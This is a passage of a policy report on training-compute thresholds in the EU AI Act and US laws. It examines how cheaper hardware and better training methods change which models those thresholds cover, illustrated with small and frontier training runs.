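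Barnett calculated that a limit of eight H100s per developer would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit on total compute set at the amount used to train GPT-2. The compute counts leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the actual research used more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total compute required grew by about 2.5 times a year.

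An idea that works in a small, inexpensive trial may not work at scale. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues point out that a change with large benefits at 10^25 FLOP may look unimpressive in a small trial, so researchers without large clusters could miss it. This matters less to a team that only wants a better $5,000 model, because it can run trials much closer to the size of its final run.

AI agents can now do some of this research. In July 2026 METR reported tests of agents on the contest to train a small GPT-2 as quickly as possible. Each agent started from the March 2026 record and tried to shorten the training time. METR compared the results with human work, which it estimates costs very roughly $2,500 per 1% improvement. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR repeated the measurements, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

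METR spent more than $10,000 on these runs and estimated that agents are more cost-effective than people only for budgets of up to about $3,000. At METR's price for human work, $3,000 buys an improvement of just over 1%. METR calls the gains modest, though it did not test people working together with agents. Further improvements were also hard to find because contributors had already optimised the program for almost two years. On nanochat, which was less tuned, an agent cut training time by 11% in about two days.

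Agents might help more with choosing text, which produced the largest gains in Patel and Han's experiments. They cite a comment by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could do much of this work by training small models on different text and comparing the results.

Faster research might still do little for small runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which, past a certain point, better algorithms don't raise capability unless training compute also grows. No one has shown that language models behave this way, but if they did, a team at that point with a fixed budget would have to wait for cheaper hardware to train a more capable model.

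### When $5,000 could buy what 10^25 FLOP buys today

At Puro-2B's accounting rate, $5,000 buys 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 820 times less than the European threshold of 10^25. If a dollar buys h times as much computing each year and methods become m times as efficient, the time needed to close the gap is:

years = log(820) ÷ log(h × m)

With hardware improvements alone (m = 1), this would take about 17 years at Epoch AI's latest rate (13 to 22 years over its 90% interval) and 26 years at the older rate of 30%. A $5,000 run would reach the lower European threshold of 10^23 FLOP sooner, in 5 to 8 years.

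Better methods make the capability affordable sooner. The table shows how many years pass before $5,000 buys the capability that a developer can get from 10^25 FLOP today.

| Yearly gain from methods | Own cards, no hardware gain | Own cards, hardware 1.3 | Own cards, hardware 1.49 | Rented H100s, hardware 1.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 26 | 17 | 21 |
| 1.57 | 15 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
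| 2 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

If methods improve by a factor of 2 a year and hardware by a factor of 1.49, this would take about six years, until late 2032. If methods improve by the often-quoted factor of 3 instead, it would take about four and a half years. The size of the budget matters less than these rates. In the six-year case, a team with $10,000 would get there about eight months sooner, and one with $1,000 about a year and a half later.

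The projection rests on several assumptions:

- The team owns its hardware and uses it as steadily as Puro-2B's accounts assume, except in the last column.
- The $5,000 pays only for the final run, and the team can copy a published recipe.
- Larger models' synthetic text remains free to download.
- Methods improve at the same rate at every scale from 10^25 FLOP down to the size of the team's run.
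- Cheap hardware can train a model of the necessary size.

The fourth assumption is probably the weakest. If some of the methods behind today's large models help only at large scale, a small run that copies them won't save as much. The fifth is also doubtful. In the six-year case, $5,000 would buy about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train a compute-optimal model with 34 billion parameters. Training a model that large would require better cards than those used for Puro-2B or a different training design.

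GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, offers a partial test of the faster rate. If better methods had cut the compute needed threefold each year since then, matching GPT-4 would now take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Qwen3-1.7B used almost that much and scores 65.5 on MMLU, against GPT-4's 86.4. A larger model trained with the same compute would do better, but the 21-point gap suggests that a threefold yearly improvement is too fast for broad knowledge. A $5,000 run could match GPT-4 around the middle of 2031 if methods improve twofold each year, or in early 2029 if they improve threefold.

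## What the thresholds in law count and whom they reach

Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for European law to presume that a model poses systemic risk. If methods become twice as efficient each year, a run that matches GPT-4 in mid-2031 will take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below every threshold in the table.

| Law | Threshold, in FLOP | Further conditions | Main duties | Status |
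|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicative) | Generates language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 (presumption) | The provider can rebut it, and the Commission can designate models below it | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security | As above |
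| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Strictest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Took effect January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Developer must be large | Safety framework, incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | None | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |

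### General-purpose models in the European Union

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set a simpler working test: the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from a text prompt. But a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the Act's definition even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can meet the definition below 10^23. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

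The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP after looking at eight models with roughly one billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Its draft had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The draft's examples included several smaller models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, and the Commission decided these did not represent the models the Act should cover. The Puro-2B run would have exceeded the draft threshold.

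A provider must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. These duties apply to anyone who places the model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Offering the model for download counts as placing it on the market.

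Releasing a model as open source exempts its provider from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but not from the duties on copyright and training content. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A licence that bans commercial use, or requires extra permission above a certain number of users, does not qualify. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

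### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks it poses to the EU, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or it becomes clear that it will. Because developers have to estimate the total before training starts, a notification can be due before the model exists. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

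A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. The most direct argument is that the model is weaker than the most advanced models, and the provider must support this with evidence such as measured or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. It does not grant exemptions for safeguards, because it treats them as managing a risk that still exists. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides, and a provider that wins must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

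The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models at the time, which the Commission says is not a fixed level of capability. A cheap model that matched GPT-4 in 2031 would therefore not have high-impact capabilities unless the most advanced models were still no better than GPT-4, however serious its risks might have seemed in 2023.

A small team can avoid the presumption by staying below 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission can still designate any model that it concludes rivals the most advanced ones in capability or impact. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the dataset, benchmark results and the number of registered users. Six months after designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

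### What counts as training compute

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it covers only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. The test for systemic risk uses a cumulative total, which also includes other computing that improved the model.

| Computing | Counts towards 10^23 | Counts towards 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
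| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the developer keeps private | No | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | No |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges or builds on | Not stated | Yes |
| Exploratory and failed experiments | No | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | No |
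| Training a reward model for reinforcement learning | No | No |

Compute used to generate private synthetic data counts even when the developer discards the output. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. The guidelines do not address whether a developer could lower its own total by publishing the text it generated.

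The exemption for teacher models can be very large. If a developer distilled a model trained with 10^26 FLOP into one trained with 10^23, the teacher's training would not count towards the smaller model's total. But the compute used by the teacher to write private training text would still count towards the 10^25 threshold.

The legal thresholds count all operations equally, whatever the number format. FP8 made Puro-2B's training about a third faster for the same quality, but it does not reduce the number of operations counted.

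Developers can estimate the total with the 6ND formula or from their use of hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation, so H × U is the speed each chip achieves. Luo and colleagues report that Puro-2B's first phase ran for 10.43 days. With 24 cards at 238 trillion operations a second each, that comes to 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The second phase ran for a reported 7.16 days on 96 cards at 192 trillion operations a second each, adding 1.14 × 10^22. The total is within 2% of the 1.68 × 10^22 given by the 6ND formula. Speeds like these are usually calculated from a similar count of operations, so the match shows that the figures are consistent but does not verify them independently.

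The 30% error that the Commission allows makes no difference to a run 600 times below the threshold, but a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used slightly more than 10^25.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that further trains someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, the Commission treats a change as significant if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

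The test is relative to the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same text takes proportionally more compute. A fixed limit would cover routine fine-tuning of large models but miss extensive retraining of small ones. The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

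A modifier that exceeds the limit must document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on all the additional duties, including notification.

### Thresholds in the United States

As signed in September 2025, California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These larger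 developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Under SB 53, a developer's status also depends on how much compute it has itself used or intends to use. A team that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning an open-weight model trained with 10^26 FLOP therefore does not take on a frontier developer's duties just because of the original developer's training run.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the computing for the distilled model itself cost more than $5 million. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act closer to California's law, so a developer should check whether the distillation rule still applies. Even if it does, it would not reach a team with $10,000,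 because $5 million is 500 times that budget. Developers should also check the current text of Illinois' SB 315 for its threshold, conditions and legal status.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set the same threshold of 10^26. Companies training models above it had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as much. That is about 23 times the compute that $10,000 buys in rented H100 time, but a well-funded university laboratory could have reached it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

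Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither the order nor the European presumption bases any duty on the compute used to run a finished model. Using more compute on each answer can make a model more capable without moving it closer to a threshold.

### How the rules apply to Puro-2B

Puro-2B's final run used about 1/6 of the compute specified in the general-purpose criterion, 1/600 of the systemic-risk threshold and 1/6,000 of the American threshold. The run is close enough to the general-purpose criterion for the counting rules to matter. The guidelines exclude the alternative versions of the second phase and the small trial models, because that work helped the final model only through what the researchers learned. They also exclude the compute that other organisations used to generate Puro-2B's synthetic text.

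A stricter rule might not change the result. The final run and the documented experiments add up to about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Even if 70-billion-parameter models generated all the synthetic text, that would add another 3.7 × 10^22. The total of about 8 × 10^22 would still be under 10^23, although it leaves out any failed runs the team did not report.

Puro-2B's status is less certain under the wording of the Act than under the compute criterion. Under one of the Act's recitals, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Puro-2B has two billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The guidelines' example of a language model outside the definition used 10^22 FLOP, but it also could not perform a wide range of tasks competently. Puro-2B can do school arithmetic, write short programs and answer exam questions in many subjects,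 though as a base model it does not reliably follow instructions. It is probably outside the definition, but not because of its compute alone.

If the model were covered, its developers would have few obligations. A university that gives a model away may not be engaged in a commercial activity. If it were, the open-source exemption would probably apply, because Luo and colleagues released the weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. They would still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content, and they have already published lists of their data sources.

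### A $7,800 modification

By the compute test, Xu, Zhou and colleagues did not become the provider of a general-purpose model when they trained VibeThinker-1.5B. The $7,800 they spent buys about 2% of the compute used to pretrain Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model their starting point was built on. The limit is a third of that pretraining compute, 17 times what they could buy. If they had been unable to estimate Alibaba's compute, the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would still have been ten times what their budget buys.

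The run nevertheless raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 6.7 to 80.3. That looks like a significant change in capability, which the compute test is supposed to detect. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could in principle assess the change directly. It would also have to consider that the model improved mostly in mathematics and programming, and was still a specialist with weak general knowledge.

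The same budget is even further below the limit when the starting model is larger. Qwen3-235B-A22B took an estimated 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a third of that is 1.6 × 10^24, about 470 times what $7,800 buys. A small team can therefore modify a far more capable model than it could pretrain, and still not become a provider.

### A frontier run

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is 46 times the European threshold and 4.6 times the American one. If a run of this size lasted 90 days at a steady speed, it would pass 10^25 FLOP by the end of the second day and 10^26 around the twentieth. The developer would know this from its plans, so it would have to notify the Commission before training began. Releasing the weights openly would not remove any of the duties.

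In California, the developer would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents regardless of its revenue. It would also need a risk framework if its annual revenue exceeded $500 million. Grok-3 itself came out before the California or EU rules applied, and its provider has until August 2027 to comply with the EU rules.

The rules are harder to apply to smaller models from the same developer. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, but they don't count the compute used to train a teacher model toward the total for a model distilled from it. A small model trained from scratch on a larger one's answers could plausibly count as a separate model below the threshold. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, being small, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

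### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that were probably below that threshold but might have exceeded it. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the total at the end of 2026 must be higher. The 33 models come from 12 developers, all of them large companies or well-funded start-ups. Mistral is the only one based in the EU.

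Many of these entries are uncertain. Epoch AI gives only nine of them a high-precision estimate and calls ten speculative. Where a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its figure of 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus comes from this method, so that model could have been below the threshold. Six other models are within 30% of 10^25, the margin of error the Commission allows.

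| Threshold | Models by mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | At least 324 | – |
| 10^25 | 33, and up to 22 more | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 | Grok-3, and possibly Claude Opus 4 | About 30 by the start of 2027 |

The figures for 10^23 and the forecast for 10^26 come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). That forecast covers only notable models and counts all versions built on one pretraining run as a single model. It gives about 10 models in its more cautious scenario and about 80 in its more aggressive one. The forecast for 10^25 comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

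The lowest threshold already covers hundreds of models, including some, such as Qwen3-1.7B, that are no larger than Puro-2B.

### The European review of 10^25

The Commission can change the systemic-risk threshold by a delegated act, without Parliament and the member states passing a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex, that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

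In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). On April 9, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and governments had urged an update but the Commission had still not committed to one.

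The 10^25 threshold appears not to have changed by the autumn of 2026. Ansari's paper, dated September 10, lists it as in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act from July 27, mainly postpones the rules for high-risk systems, bans some uses and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies. The summary published with it mentions no change to the threshold.

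Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a delegated act, so one adopted in October or later would usually not take effect before 2027. The 10^25 threshold therefore probably still applies in December 2026, though no source from the final months of the year confirms it.

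## Whether a fixed threshold still works as costs fall

Better methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so capable models appear below a fixed threshold. Cheaper chips let more developers afford a given amount of compute, so more models cross the threshold. Critics of fixed thresholds cite both effects, although the first is a reason to lower the threshold and the second is usually a reason to raise it.

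### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Some critics object to compute as a measure of risk. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) questions whether a model's risks change at a particular amount of compute. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She concludes that thresholds in their current form are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. She also notes that no model in use at the time met the criteria of the US executive order, and argues that regulators were preparing for dangers they expected from future models while paying too little attention to the harms of existing ones.

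Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter, even though they too consider it a crude measure of risk. They argue that a crude measure is good enough if crossing the threshold leads only to light, provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. Other laws already work this way, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. That number is easy to check and picks out the platforms worth examining, though reaching it doesn't itself make a platform dangerous.

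Heim and Koessler want most AI rules to have no compute threshold, which also answers part of Hooker's complaint about existing harms. Discrimination by hiring software, for example, depends on how an employer uses a model, and copyright problems can arise with a model of any size.

The results of cheap runs support using compute as a rough filter. GPT-4 took an estimated 1,200 times as much training compute as Puro-2B and beats it easily on every test. Small differences in compute are a much weaker guide to performance. Falcon-H1-Deep-1.5B scored eight points higher than Qwen2-1.5B on Luo and colleagues' 15 tests, with less than half the compute. A threshold can therefore separate a 10^22 FLOP run from a 10^26 FLOP run if the models are about the same age, but it can't reliably separate models trained with 8 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP by capability.

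The case for using compute as a first filter is strong when the filter flags a harmless model, because a closer look can correct the error after some wasted work. But a dangerous model that the filter misses may never get a closer look, so the case also depends on dangerous models staying above the threshold.

### Capable models below the threshold

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of m each year, a threshold meant to follow the capability that 10^25 FLOP bought at the start would have to fall over t years to:

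T = 10^25 ÷ m^t

Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that the European threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier, so the table starts at the end of 2023.

| Date | Methods twice as efficient each year | Three times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| End of 2028 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| End of 2030 | 7.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

A run the size of Puro-2B's would reach the original capability in late 2029 at the faster rate and in early 2033 at the slower one. The slower rate fits the evidence on broad knowledge better. At either rate, a threshold fixed at 10^25 already misses some models whose capabilities would have taken enough compute to cross it in 2023.

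*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers the best reply to this erosion argument, describing two simultaneous effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given capability costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, including for the largest developers. By the time a small team can reproduce last year's capability, the large developers have usually built more capable models. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore tend to appear first at the companies that spend the most.

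A simple calculation shows how much time this could give governments. Suppose a large developer spends S on a run, a small team spends s, and the cost of any given capability falls by a factor of g each year. The small team can then reproduce the large developer's capability after:

delay = log(S ÷ s) ÷ log(g)

If the large developer spends 1,000 times as much as a small team and costs fall to a third each year, the small team gets the same capabilities 6.3 years later. Pilz and colleagues add that the largest developers have been doubling their spending on training about every two years. At that rate, if small teams' budgets stay the same, the delay grows by about four months each year.

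A threshold that misses cheap copies is still useful if it covers the first model with a dangerous capability. Before the copies appear, regulators can require the model's developer to test for dangers and share what it learns. Companies can also use the strongest models for defence during that time, for example to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

This reply has limits, most of which Pilz and colleagues acknowledge. Some capabilities can be harmful regardless of what stronger models can do, such as giving someone workable help in making a pathogen. A better model may help defenders in computer security, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Small developers can also catch up if capability reaches a ceiling.

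Some dangers might not start at large developers. The protein-structure model AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP, by Pilz and colleagues' figures. That much compute would cost about $230 on H100s at $3.25 an hour and 40% utilisation. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for specialised biological tools, because data quality matters much more for these tools and far more people can afford the compute.

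Puro-2B, a cheaply trained model, matched PaLM on school arithmetic four years after PaLM, but by then frontier models had moved on to much longer tasks. It still had not caught up with the models of 2022 in broad knowledge. A regulator can't assume that a hazardous skill will become cheap at the same rate as general ability, because a team that aims for one skill can reach it sooner.

The European definition of systemic risk fits only one side of this argument. It is tied to the most advanced models, so as they improve, it stops covering older capabilities, including any that were always harmful, and covers new ones instead.

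Even so, Heim and Koessler think a threshold should fall no faster than the capability-preserving rate. The risk from a capability also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, would make the same biological knowledge less dangerous. If defences improve quickly enough, a threshold could stay where it is or rise.

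Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, is less optimistic. He studies a much stricter system, in which governments ban all training above a compute threshold and monitor every large group of AI chips. As methods improve, governments have to lower the threshold and monitor ever smaller groups. The system probably becomes unworkable if someone can train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. At the speed of Puro-2B's first phase, one RTX 5090 would do 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, so training a dangerous model would have to take less than about 10^22 FLOP for that to happen.

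Barnett wants governments to act before training because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train may run on only a few. Missing one training run could be disastrous under a ban, but a reporting law can still work if it misses some models, provided it still covers the developers most likely to find new dangers.

### What training compute leaves out

A developer can also improve a model in ways that add little to its total training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four of them in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* and suggest how regulators should adjust the way they count compute.

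| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning of a finished model | No single figure | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Reuse, such as distilling a larger model | Up to about tenfold | Allow for this saving when applying the threshold |
| Expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training | 20% to 76% | Allow for this saving |
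| Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute to produce each answer | About a hundredfold | Take inference compute into account |

The 15% rule for fine-tuning comes from a scaling law. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the loss varies by about 1% between comparable runs, so a real improvement should lower it by about 2%. If the loss falls as compute to the power of −0.15, the compute has to grow by a factor of:

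0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

They round the 14.4% increase up to 15%. The result is very sensitive to the exponent. With Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of −0.05, a 2% improvement would take about 50% more compute.

The rule would spare small teams because of the cost of reaching its threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 10^26 FLOP costs around $100 million, so fine-tuning with more than 15% of that compute would cost over $15 million. Regulators also would not have to track every modified model. By the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama.

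But the rule would miss VibeThinker-1.5B, whose large gain in mathematics took only about 2% of the compute used to pretrain its starting model. Loss on general text measures broad ability, so it can hardly change even when a model becomes much better at one subject. A 15% limit is far too high for a regulator worried about a single hazardous skill.

Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute and exclude fine-tuning. They argue that the scaling laws that justify thresholds describe pretraining, and that developers can't reasonably recalculate the total for every modified version. They would set the threshold with some margin, perhaps a factor of ten, for later improvements. They expected that such improvements would not let a model catch up with one pretrained on orders of magnitude more compute. VibeThinker-1.5B's results suggest that this is true for general knowledge but not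 for mathematics.

Distillation leaves a similar gap, and its savings vary too much for a single correction factor. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which the best distilled models matched the performance of ordinary ones with 60% less compute. They also cite MiniMA, which took a fiftieth of its teacher's compute but was smaller, so that comparison doesn't show a saving at equal capability. Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a distilled model below 10^25 FLOP can still fall under the European rules, because the Commission can also classify models by their capabilities.

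Inference compute, the compute used to run a finished model, is harder to fit into a threshold. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this extra compute could let a model below a training threshold match models above it.

Suppose that, at the exchange rate Pistillo and Villalobos suggest, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can match one trained with 10^26 by using 1,000 times the usual compute per answer. If both models are compute-optimal, the smaller has about 91 billion parameters. It normally uses about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. With 1,000 times that compute, each answer costs about $0.42 in H100 time. The larger model would cost $225 million more to train, so it would pay for itself only after more than 500 million answers. Someone who needed 10,000 answers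 could get them from the smaller model for about $4,200.

That calculation assumes 40% utilisation, which is optimistic for generating text. It also assumes that someone else has already trained and released the smaller model, since training alone would cost over $2 million. Under those assumptions, inference compute matters most to a user who wants answers to a few difficult questions, and that user may have a small budget.

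Extra attempts help more with some tasks than with others. If a model solves a problem in 0.6% of its attempts, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, but the user still has to recognise it. A program can check many answers in mathematics and programming, whereas checking a plan for a laboratory experiment may take weeks. The gain is also limited because extra attempts do not help with problems the model never solves. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the inference compute might waste most of it, and that researchers need considerable time to find methods that overcome such plateaus.

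Regulators could count inference compute toward the threshold, but the total would then depend on each use of the model as well as the model itself. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes this as a serious problem and suggests that a second, lower pretraining threshold might be one way to keep using training compute.

Another approach is to regulate the use of models directly. Ansari's *Beyond Training* assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict that use, and finds that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. These methods work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't especially skilled. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model. Ansari's ratings mainly concern large commercial providers, so they are weak evidence that the methods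 would work for a downloaded model on a private machine. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than recording a few large training runs does.

### Ordinary models above the threshold

Some capable models fall below the threshold, and many ordinary ones will exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. It also forecasts that the number added each year will increase, which could strain regulators and burden more developers.

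Cheaper hardware is one reason a fixed threshold covers more developers over time. At $3.25 an hour and 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP now costs about $23 million in rented H100 time. If computing per dollar kept growing by 49% a year and rental prices fell to match, the same computation would cost about $3 million in five years. A threshold that once applied only to very large companies would then apply to ordinary start-ups too.

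Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper chips, unlike better methods, don't make a model at the threshold any more dangerous. Raising the threshold to offset cheaper chips reduces paperwork but leaves more models without oversight. Lowering it to offset better methods also has a drawback, because a lower threshold applies to developers with less money as well. The AI Act requires the Commission to take both algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency" into account. Heim and Koessler suspect that its drafters may have misunderstood the effect of hardware efficiency.

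### Raising or lowering the number

The simplest response to a growing list of models above the threshold is to raise the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. This would place no burden on small teams and would let regulators concentrate on the largest runs. However, Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 and forecast about 30 above 10^26 by the start of 2027. The counts are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a tenfold increase would delay the list's growth by only about a year and a half.

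A threshold could also move automatically. In *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere asks policymakers to consider dynamic thresholds, along with other criteria and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Cohere develops AI models, and its primer builds on Hooker's essay, which she wrote as head of the company's research group. Heim and Koessler describe a dynamic threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. If Grok-3 were still the largest known run, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

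A threshold set relative to the largest training runs would keep the list of covered models short. It would also remove older capabilities from oversight whenever a developer trained a larger model. GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would already be exempt. Regulators would need reliable figures for the largest runs, and smaller developers would find it harder to predict whether a planned model would be covered.

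Lowering the threshold would have the opposite effect. Barnett's argument supports lowering it if the aim is to keep covering the same capability. The table applies several possible thresholds to four models from earlier sections.

| Rule | Puro-2B | VibeThinker-1.5B | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | No | No | No | Yes |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | No | No | No | Yes |
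| Above 10^24 FLOP | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10^22 FLOP, not counting the starting model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10^22 FLOP, counting the starting model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would cover Puro-2B. It would miss VibeThinker-1.5B, which is much better at mathematics than Puro-2B, unless the rule also counted the compute used to train the model it was built from. The threshold would also apply to hundreds of other models, since at least 324 had exceeded 10^23 FLOP by mid-2025.

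A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would place a considerable burden on small teams. A run of that size costs about $23,000 on rented H100s, or $4,100 at the hourly rate in Puro-2B's accounts, so even a few days of legal work could cost as much as the training. The European Commission considered a threshold this low for general-purpose models and dropped it. The case for one is weak unless tests show that models of this size can do serious harm.

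A threshold of 10^24 FLOP is easier to justify, because it would cover large open-weight models such as Qwen3-235B-A22B but not teams with budgets of a few thousand dollars. A run of that size costs about $2.3 million on rented H100s. The threshold would still bring in many models that pose little risk, so any duties should be light.

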